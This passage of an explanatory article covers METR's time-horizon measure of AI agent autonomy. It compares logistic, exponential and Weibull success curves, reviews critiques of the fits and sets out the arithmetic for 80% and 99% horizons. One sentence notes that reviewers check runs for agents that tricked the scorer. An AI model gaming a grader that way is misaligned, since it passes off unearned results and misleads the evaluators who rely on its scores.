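# Forecasting AI agents' autonomy when several failure models fit the data equally well

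## Time horizons and the three curves

An AI agent's time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can finish on its own, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent here is a language model plus the software (the "scaffold") that lets it run commands, read the results and continue without human input. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour has an even chance, according to METR's statistical fit, of completing tasks that take a skilled person one hour. The horizons of the best agents have grown very fast since 2019, and forecasters extrapolate that growth to estimate when agents will handle projects that now take people weeks or months.

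Decisions about agents often depend on success rates far from 50%, though. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know which tasks it completes 99 times in 100. A safety evaluator may worry about a small chance that the agent completes a task that would take a person two weeks. Both questions depend on how the success rate changes with task length on either side of the 50% point. At least three formulas describe that change about equally well in the range where METR has plenty of data, but their predictions differ considerably outside it.

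### How METR measures an agent

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts from 170 tasks in three collections. Sixty-six are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come mainly from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to around thirty hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR counts as eight hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data between formats by inferring the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a trading backtester in graphics-card code, with the aim of making it thirty times faster, takes eight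 hours.

People then did the tasks while being timed. For the longer tasks, METR used professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits how much one very slow person can raise the result. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher or outside expert guesses the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that such guesses make up 29% of the human times in the newer data.

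These times are rough. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put 80% of single attempts within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the guesses within a factor of four. An "hour" on this scale also means an hour for a competent person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

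The agent gets the same instructions and tools, and attempts each task several times. The original study used about eight attempts per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new results, lists six. Each attempt is a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for agents that tricked the scorer. The time the agent takes doesn't affect the result (it is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes). A task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up.

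In the last step, METR plots each agent's success against the logarithm of human time and fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape, by choosing the two parameters that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Some tasks are near-duplicates, such as building a three-by-three and a five-by-five crossword, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. The agent's horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026 the fit also penalized steep slopes, which METR later described as a mistake. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

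Nguyen and Fithian give the cleanest definition of the time horizon. An agent's success curve is its average success rate over all tasks of human time t, as a function of t. If the curve falls steadily, the agent's horizon at success rate q is the human time at which the curve equals q. This definition applies to any steadily falling curve, at every rate the curve passes through. METR uses a logistic only to fit a curve to a limited number of points.

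Because the success curve is an average over tasks, a 50% success rate is ambiguous. The agent might always solve half of the two-hour tasks and never the other half, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each one. METR reports that the truth is between these two cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average hides such differences between tasks of equal length, which statisticians call heterogeneity, or frailty.

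### Two data releases and a shortage of long tasks

METR has published its run data in two main versions. The first, now known as TH1.0, contains the 170 tasks of the 2025 study. The second, TH1.1, came out in January 2026 with METR's announcement *Time Horizon 1.1*. It contains 228 tasks, of which 66 are from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks, and revised 53 that it found confusing, mis-scored or badly timed. It also moved its tests to different software, which on its own changed the results only slightly.

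Most of these tasks are short. TH1.0 had 14 that take a person eight hours or more, and TH1.1 has 31. METR had timed people on five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. No task takes more than thirty hours.

That gap was tolerable when the best agents had horizons of an hour, but it matters much more now. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even that interval was an improvement, because on the older tasks the upper limit had been more than four times the estimate. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the twelve hours literally, because there are so few very long tasks and so many of their human completion times are guesses.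 A handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from just under twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench problems. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original suite. Nearly all the arguments about which curve to use have been based on TH1.0 and TH1.1.

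### Three formulas

In the table below, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and S is the probability of success. Each row is one of the three candidate curves, and the last column gives the horizon at any success rate p.

| Curve | Success on a task of human time t | Horizon at success rate p |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | S = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β) |
| Exponential | S = 2^(−t/h) | h · log₂(1/p) |
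| Weibull | S = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^κ) | h · (log₂(1/p))^(1/κ) |

Setting t equal to h gives one half in every row, so h means the same thing throughout.

Under the logistic curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (h/t)^β. Each doubling of human time therefore multiplies the odds by 2^(−β), which halves them when β = 1 and reduces them less when β is smaller. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as an S-shaped function of β(log h − log t). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses the form in the table and calls it log-logistic, its name in survival analysis. Nguyen and Fithian use base-2 logarithms, so their β must be divided by ln 2, about 0.69, to match the one here.

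The exponential curve assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent's chance of making a fatal error in the next minute of human-equivalent work, given no failure so far, is always the same. The horizon is then a half-life, so half the attempts succeed on a task one horizon long, a quarter on a task two horizons long, and an eighth on a task three horizons long. The curve's only free parameter is h.

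Engineers use the Weibull curve for parts that wear out or wear in. Its hazard rises steadily with t when the shape parameter κ is above 1, falls steadily when κ is below 1, and is constant when κ = 1, which gives the exponential. The curve is usually written as exp(−(t/s)^κ), as in Zhao, where s is a scale parameter that does not directly give the 50% horizon h. Replacing s with h/(ln 2)^(1/κ) gives the version in the table. The hazard here describes a curve fitted across many different tasks, and it is disputed whether it also describes how an agent fails within a single task.

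The last column takes a line of algebra in each case: set S equal to p and solve for t.

- For the logistic, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) rearranges to (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1. Taking the β-th root gives t. At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β).
- For the exponential, take base-2 logarithms of p = 2^(−t/h), which gives t/h = log₂(1/p) at once. At p = 0.8 that is 0.32, so every agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, whatever the agent.
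- For the Weibull, exp(−ln 2 · x) is the same as 2^(−x), so (t/h)^κ = log₂(1/p), and a κ-th root finishes it.

### A one-hour agent

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its Weibull curve has κ = 0.6. This is the low end of the range Zhao reports from the analyst Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to state-of-the-art models and got values of κ from 0.6 to 0.9. For a fair comparison, the logistic curve must be equally steep at 60 minutes. Plotted against ln t, the logistic curve has slope −β/4 there and the Weibull curve has slope −κ(ln 2)/2. These are equal when β = 2κ ln 2, which is 0.83 for κ = 0.6.

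A β of 0.83 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a gap of roughly five across their models. The exponential has no shape parameter to adjust, so it shares only the 50% horizon of 60 minutes with the other two curves, and it is about 1.7 times as steep there.

| | Logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
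| 99% horizon | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on a 30-minute task | 64% | 63% | 71% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 36% | 35% | 25% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 13% | 6% | 0.1% |

These calculations check a few entries by hand. The logistic 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.83) = 60 × 0.188, or 11.3 minutes. The Weibull 80% horizon is 60 × (log₂ 1.25)^(1/0.6) = 60 × 0.322^(1/0.6) = 60 × 0.151, or 9.1 minutes. A ten-hour task is ten times the one-hour 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^0.83) = 1/7.76 under the logistic, 2^(−3.98) under the Weibull, and 2^(−10), or one in 1,024, under the exponential.

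The ranking of the three curves depends on task length. The exponential gives the longest 99% horizon, about 17 times that of the Weibull, which gives the shortest. On the ten-hour task, the exponential predicts by far the lowest chance of success and the logistic the highest. The logistic is also above the Weibull on both sides of the 60-minute mark, although the two are equally steep there. So it makes little sense to call any of these curves the cautious choice without saying what one is being cautious about. A manager who uses the exponential will trust the agent with longer unsupervised jobs than the other curves would support, while an evaluator who uses it will nearly rule out a ten-hour success that has a one-in-eight chance under the logistic.

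In the middle of the range, between 15 minutes and four hours, the logistic and Weibull curves in this example never differ by more than four percentage points.

The two ends of the curves are hard to observe for different reasons. METR has tasks of a few seconds, so the 99% horizons in the table are within the range of the data. But on a 14-second task the logistic implies a failure rate of 1%, the Weibull about 2.5% and the exponential about 0.3%, and with a few dozen tasks of that size, a couple of badly worded questions would obscure the difference. METR gives much the same reason for not publishing 99% horizons, saying that it would need many more very short tasks and that the estimate would be more sensitive to broken ones. At the long end, data are scarce. If the one-hour agent attempted each of 31 ten-hour tasks once, the logistic would predict four successes on average, the Weibull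 two and the exponential none.

### The success curve and the trend

A forecast of autonomy has two layers that are easy to confuse. The success curve relates a single agent's chance of completing a task to the time the task takes a human. The trend relates the horizons of different agents to their release dates. Kwa and colleagues first fit a logistic curve to each agent to get its horizon, then fit a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the first step doesn't use release dates, so the steady growth on METR's chart doesn't come from the logistic curve.

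"Exponential" can describe a success curve with a constant hazard or a trend with a constant doubling time. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. When METR reports that an exponential fits far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, it means the trend.

Systematic errors can also shift the horizons a lot while barely affecting the doubling time. If METR picked unusually hard two-hour tasks, every agent's horizon would come out too short by a similar factor, so the doubling time would hardly change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor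 of 2.3 in either direction.

However, the trend depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days on TH1.0 and 131 days on TH1.1, using the same form of success curve for both. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models (one version of GPT-4 lost 57%) and raised them for recent ones (GPT-5 gained 55%), which made the trend line steeper.

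In all three formulas, the horizon at success rate p is h times a number that depends only on p and the curve's shape. If the shape stays the same from one generation of agents to the next, the 80% and 99% horizons therefore double at the same rate as the 50% horizon. This seems about right for the 80% horizon, since Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 213 days for it and 212 days for the 50% horizon. METR expects the same at higher success rates but has not measured it.

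Under that assumption, changing the curve shifts the trend's starting point but not its pace. The one-hour agent's 99% horizon is 52 seconds on the exponential and 3 seconds on the Weibull, a gap of about four doublings, and how long those take depends on the trend. If β or κ drifts as agents improve, the gap widens or narrows, and the forecaster has to model the drift too. METR's published intervals account for neither the gap nor any drift in the parameters. They come from resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and fitting the same logistic curve each time, so they leave out structural uncertainty, the possibility that another form of curve is the right one.

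## The case for the logistic curve

METR borrowed its curve from educational testing. A raw exam score depends on which questions were asked, so 70% on an easy exam may show less ability than 50% on a hard one. Item response theory, a branch of statistics, deals with this problem by rating each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends on the gap between the two. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty.

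The usual version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · (ability − difficulty)))

where b is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of METR's original study, explain how their formula departs from this one. They set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time, ln t. An agent's ability is then the logarithm of its horizon, ln h, because the agent has an even chance when ability and difficulty are equal. Since e^(−β(ln h − ln t)) is the same thing as (t/h)^β, the result is the logistic curve METR fits. They also attach the slope to the agent instead of the task, so each agent has a single β.

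Examiners normally estimate how hard questions are from all the students' answers, so one student's score can change when other students sit the exam. METR sets each task's difficulty beforehand by measuring how long people take to do it. It can therefore compute each agent's horizon separately and express it in minutes of human working time instead of on an abstract scale.

On this reading, the logistic curve doesn't describe when in a task an agent fails. Two agents could each pass 40% of two-hour tasks, but one might fail by misreading the instructions in the first minute, and the other by working well until the end and then submitting something it never tested. Their success curves could be identical, because METR fits the curve to the task's human completion time and a single pass or fail for each attempt. METR fitted the same kind of curve to a version of GPT-4 and to OpenAI's o1, which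 tended to fail in different ways. In the transcripts of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, and o1 in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of maths and programming puzzles, makes a similar case for the logistic curve. It treats the curve as a summary that doesn't assume exponential decay, though it needs one extra parameter per model.

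### Whether human time measures difficulty

The argument from test theory depends on human time being a good measure of difficulty, but two tasks can take equally long and seem very different in difficulty. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the study's co-authors, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a few minutes for someone who knows how to do it.

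Rein answers that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Many benchmarks already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and models that do very well on those still fail at mundane jobs with many steps. He thinks of human time as a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task requires. He also prefers it to the share of people who succeed, because people fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool. But he doesn't claim that METR tried every possible measure and found this one best.

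Human time is a fairly good substitute for difficulty on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 (in absolute value) between the logarithm of a task's human time and the average success rate of all models on it. *BRIDGE* (2026) tests the premise more directly by estimating each task's difficulty from models' results alone and then comparing it with human time. A straight line relating difficulty to log human time has an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. Some of that agreement is to be expected, though, because the tasks range from one second to thirty hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking a file name from training a neural network.

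Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time by keeping the test-theory model but replacing the line with a flexible curve that could only rise or stay level. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The bend mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the flexible and straight versions nearly coincide.

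Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives METR some surprising support. When they rescaled the ability estimates from their own model, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. So METR's numbers seem to be a good measure of ability, in the sense used in exam scoring, even where "minutes of human time" is a slightly wrong label for them.

The premise can fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's follow-up work, which found only a weak link between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. Thomas Kwa, the original study's lead author, gives another case in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). The price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, ought to track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price doesn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still doesn't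 know why.

### Why METR stops at 80%

The 50% horizon is the natural number to report from this model because it is the point where ability equals difficulty, and the fit produces it directly as h. METR added the 80% horizon, which Kwa calls "kind of an afterthought", to check whether choosing 50% had affected the trend.

METR accepts that very high success rates can matter. Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, but he objects that METR's tasks can't support measurements at such high rates. A 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, and METR's whole TH1.1 suite has only 228. The figure of 300 is plausible because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tasks in a row about one time in twenty, so even a perfect score would only just establish, at 95% confidence, that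 the failure rate is below 1%.

The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, a flawless agent would score 98% at every task length, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

METR nevertheless expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same pace. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, and their doubling times will agree whenever the fitted slopes show no drift from one generation of agents to the next. Since the slopes could have drifted, the agreement is evidence about β, but it isn't evidence about how often agents fail at easy work.

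Kwa points out that because the logistic curve has only two parameters, an agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Its extra successes on long tasks flatten the best-fitting curve, which then drops below 80% at a shorter task length. He would prefer a curve that can bend separately at the top and bottom. METR hasn't adopted one, partly because it has too few tasks to fit more parameters and partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand. Computing time is also a concern, since reproducing METR's analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

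### What the slope absorbs

The 80% horizon has also caused confusion about what the logistic averages over. Suppose an agent has a steep curve on tasks of average difficulty for their length, with h = 60 minutes and β = 2. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is 30 minutes. Suppose also that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and that one standard deviation of difficulty has the same effect as a fivefold change in human time. Averaged over all tasks, the success curve is still close to a logistic with h = 60 minutes, but β is only about 0.9. The 80% horizon drops to about 13 minutes because, at that length, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

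In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) refitted METR's data with a model that explicitly includes this variation. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR had in effect described tasks of average difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss got 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 48 seconds for a randomly chosen one.

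People from METR replied that their logistic already includes the variation in difficulty. METR fits it to every task at each length, easy and hard, so this variation flattens the slope, as in the example above. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say METR's figure described average tasks, though he doubted that it properly described random ones either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent top agents. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's guessed human times as real differences in difficulty, which seems likely to explain at least part of the gap between their estimates. Still, two analysts who both started from test theory disagreed by nearly a factor of twenty about the 80% horizon, which is a reason to doubt extrapolations to 99%.

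### Failures on easy tasks

The most thorough test of the logistic curve is Alexander Barry's note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Barry starts with very short tasks. A logistic curve's predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so a steep curve implies almost no failures on tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes. But in Kwa and colleagues' results, several models from the GPT-4 era failed 1% to 3% of the single-step tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 seconds.

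A few such failures can affect the whole curve because METR fits it by maximum likelihood, which penalizes each result by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.7, while failing one with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. The fit keeps the total penalty lowest by flattening the curve, so that it no longer implies near-certain success on easy tasks. The data on long tasks do little to prevent this, because the suite has no tasks longer than thirty hours. The flatter curve falls to 80% at too short a task length and, for a strong agent, to 50% at too long a one.

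Barry demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the longest horizon at the time. He changed only the data for tasks under 15 minutes, so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on all of them. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this experiment, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

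The two pairs of horizons determine the slopes, and β rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9 when the easy failures disappear. With those slopes, the formula for the 99% horizon gives about 20 seconds for the real Opus 4.6 and between three and four minutes for the altered one. This difference of more than tenfold is a good illustration of why METR publishes neither number.

The easy failures may come from flaws in the test, such as ambiguous questions or faulty scoring, in which case the altered data are closer to the truth and the published slope is too shallow. Or agents may have a small failure rate that doesn't shrink as tasks get shorter, in which case no logistic curve has the right shape for the shortest tasks. Barry's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

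### The regularization error

The penalty on steep slopes, which METR corrected in March 2026, had also been flattening METR's curves. The software maximized the likelihood minus a multiple of β². This is called regularization, and it is often used to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean, implausibly, that task length has no effect on success.

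The size and direction of the error depended on the agent. The strongest agents pass most of the suite, so their 50% horizons lie among the longest tasks, and the penalty lengthened them further by flattening the curve. For the weakest agents, which fail most of the suite, the same flattening shortened the 50% horizon. Progress therefore looked slightly faster than it was. The penalty also shortened the 80% horizons of almost all agents. METR's code still includes the penalty, but its weight is now too small to have any practical effect.

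### Eleven alternatives

Barry then fitted eleven other models to the same data, most of them meant to be less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

- One gives all agents the same slope. Barry had tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average, and found that predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving the harder he pulled.
- Two put a ceiling on the logistic by multiplying it by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least one task in 200 however short the task is. He took the number loosely from research on people, who fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. The second of these also allows for repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together.
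- One uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% very slowly. At a task length where a logistic implies a 1% failure rate, a Cauchy curve with the same midpoint and steepness there implies about 9%.
- One is the Weibull curve.
- Two, a logistic and a Cauchy, minimize squared errors instead of maximizing likelihood, which limits how much one confident miss can cost.
- Four use no formula for the success curve. The simplest is a rolling average of success over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

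For Opus 4.6, estimates of the 50% horizon differ by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and estimates of the 80% horizon differ by a factor of about 2. Estimates for other agents generally vary less. Compared with METR's logistic, the alternatives lower the estimates of recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise those of their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

An agent's repeated attempts at a task do tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time if every attempt were independent and succeeded with the probability on the fitted logistic. The real figure is 83%. This doesn't make the average success curve wrong, as they point out, but it means METR learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from single attempts at eight different tasks.

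### METR's reply

Barry concludes that none of this overturns METR's results. Most of the alternatives stay inside METR's published intervals, which are very wide. Cutting Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon by 35% leaves nearly eight hours, well inside its interval. He is less certain about errors in the human times, which could lower the longest horizons further.

He thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The choice of tasks often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and METR's intervals include this uncertainty because METR resamples the tasks. The RE-Bench problems show how a few tasks can affect the results. Claude Opus 4.5 never passed the one on training a small chat model, while Opus 4.6 passed it every time. On a problem about repairing a scrambled neural network, the pass rate rose from 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not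 trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimization problems.

This defense works well for the 50% horizon, and reasonably well for the 80% horizon if nobody needs that estimate to within a factor of two. But the alternatives mostly lower the 50% estimate and raise the 80% estimate. That pattern suggests the logistic has a bias, which a wide interval doesn't correct.

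The defense also doesn't extend to very high success rates, where the estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the assumptions. With Barry's ceiling of 0.995, an agent can have a 99% horizon. If he had used the other end of the range for human error, one failure in 100, no task would be short enough for the curve to reach 99%, though the 50% horizon would hardly change.

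## The case for modelling failure as a hazard

The logistic curve describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. Many sixteen-hour tasks look like two eight-hour tasks in a row, so it isn't obvious why an agent that can do eight-hour tasks can't do these too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple explanation. It treats a task as a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so longer tasks have more chances to fail. If the chance of failing is the same at every step, the success rate decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive sample does with time.

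### Ord's half-life

In the simplest version, a task consists of n subtasks of equal length. The agent passes each with probability q, independently of the others, and must pass them all, so it completes the task with probability q^n. Since n is proportional to human time, the probability of success falls exponentially with human time.

Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but Ord points out that they don't have to. It is enough that the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on how long the whole stretch takes a person, however one cuts it up. If S(t) is the chance of getting through t minutes of work, this means that

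S(a + b) = S(a) · S(b)

for any two lengths a and b. The only steadily falling curves with this property are exponentials, S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard per minute of human time. Setting S to one half gives a half-life of ln 2/λ, which is the agent's 50% horizon. For an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes, six ten-minute pieces give a success rate of 0.891^6, or 50%. One 20-minute piece followed by forty one-minute pieces gives 0.794 × 0.630, which is also 50%.

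An agent with a constant hazard rate is exactly as likely to get through the next ten minutes of a task after fifty minutes of work as it was at the start. Ord thinks this would be a surprising property for something that reasons. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This is Ord's answer to the puzzle about sixteen-hour tasks. He also takes the model's success as indirect evidence that current agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed step would not fail the whole task because of it.

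Ord checked the fit by eye, drawing exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. He found that they matched the data better than the logistic for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. Because the fits were about equally good, he preferred the simpler exponential, which has one free parameter while the logistic has two. He called for a formal comparison of the two curves, which his essay does not include.

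Comparing an agent's 50% and 80% horizons gives a sharper test. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, should have had an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. That is fair for one agent, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, not the roughly one third expected under a constant hazard.

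### From 50% to 99%

The model is useful in practice because one number, the half-life, gives the horizon at every success rate. The table below lists Ord's conversions. It also shows the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it, first using Ord's seven-month doubling time and then the 131-day doubling time METR later measured on TH1.1.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 131 days |
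|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

Ord rounds the delays for a seven-month doubling time to one, two, four and six years. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which adds a delay of 3.3 doublings, or about two years at his pace and 14 months at the faster one.

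The version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* on Ord's website adds an argument meant to apply to any survival curve. Ord writes that if the hazard drops by some factor at every point in a task, every horizon grows by the same factor. METR found matching doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, which would then suggest that the hazard halves every seven months, whether or not it is constant within a task.

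Halving the hazard doubles every horizon if the hazard is constant, but not in general. Dividing the hazard by k everywhere turns a success rate of S into S^(1/k). On a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, times longer, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. On a logistic curve with β = 1, halving the hazard triples the 50% horizon but multiplies the 80% horizon by only 2.25. The matching doubling times are therefore as compatible with a Weibull curve with fixed κ as with a constant hazard, and the estimated rate at which the hazard falls depends on which curve is assumed.

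Ord thought the hazard was only roughly constant, and that METR's data didn't yet justify a more complicated model. He wanted a baseline, so that departures from it might give hints about what agents do wrong. He also didn't know whether the pattern would hold beyond METR's tasks, which all allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and put few limits on resources.

### People outlast the exponential

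METR's plot of human success rates already showed one departure from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that were an hour and a half long. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours.

Ord saw two possible reasons. People may be better than agents at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes, in which case current AI has a notable weakness on long work. Or the plot may mix people of different ability. Suppose half the people have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight hours. The group's success rate falls to 50% at about 2.4 hours, and a constant hazard would then predict 10% at eight hours. The true figure is 25%, even though nobody gets more reliable as the task goes on, because nearly everyone still going at eight hours comes from the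 stronger half.

METR fits each agent separately, so the agents' curves don't have this particular problem. But Ord noted in a footnote that tasks of differing difficulty could flatten those curves in the same way.

### Whether tasks behave like chains

One objection to the chain picture is that it makes every minute of work equally dangerous, whereas long tasks have more steps and are also more likely to contain a really hard one. Jacob Hilton built a rival model on this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post on LessWrong. In his model, a task gets one random draw for each unit of its length, and an agent gets a fixed number of draws, which is higher for more capable agents. The agent succeeds if the largest draw is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the largest, so an agent with m draws succeeds at a task with n draws with probability m/(m + n). If n is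 proportional to human time, this becomes h/(h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1.

So Hilton, unlike METR, predicts the slope in advance. When he ran METR's code, the slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1. He attributed the shortfall to noise in the human times, which flattens the curve. METR's penalty on steep slopes, still in the code at the time, would also have lowered the slopes.

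Hilton didn't think either model was quite right. His own leaves out failures on steps easier than the hardest one, and Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he preferred a model in which the agent must pass every step in turn, with a probability that varies from step to step. If the probabilities are all equal, this is Ord's constant-hazard model, and if one hard step accounts for most of the risk of failure, it resembles Hilton's. Ord called the constant hazard a null hypothesis that he expected a better model to replace eventually.

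Neither of them had examined the individual steps within a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did, using a task simple enough to rule out failures of planning or knowledge. A model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common words. On each turn it received a word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

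If step accuracy p is constant and any error is fatal, the number of steps a model can complete at success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

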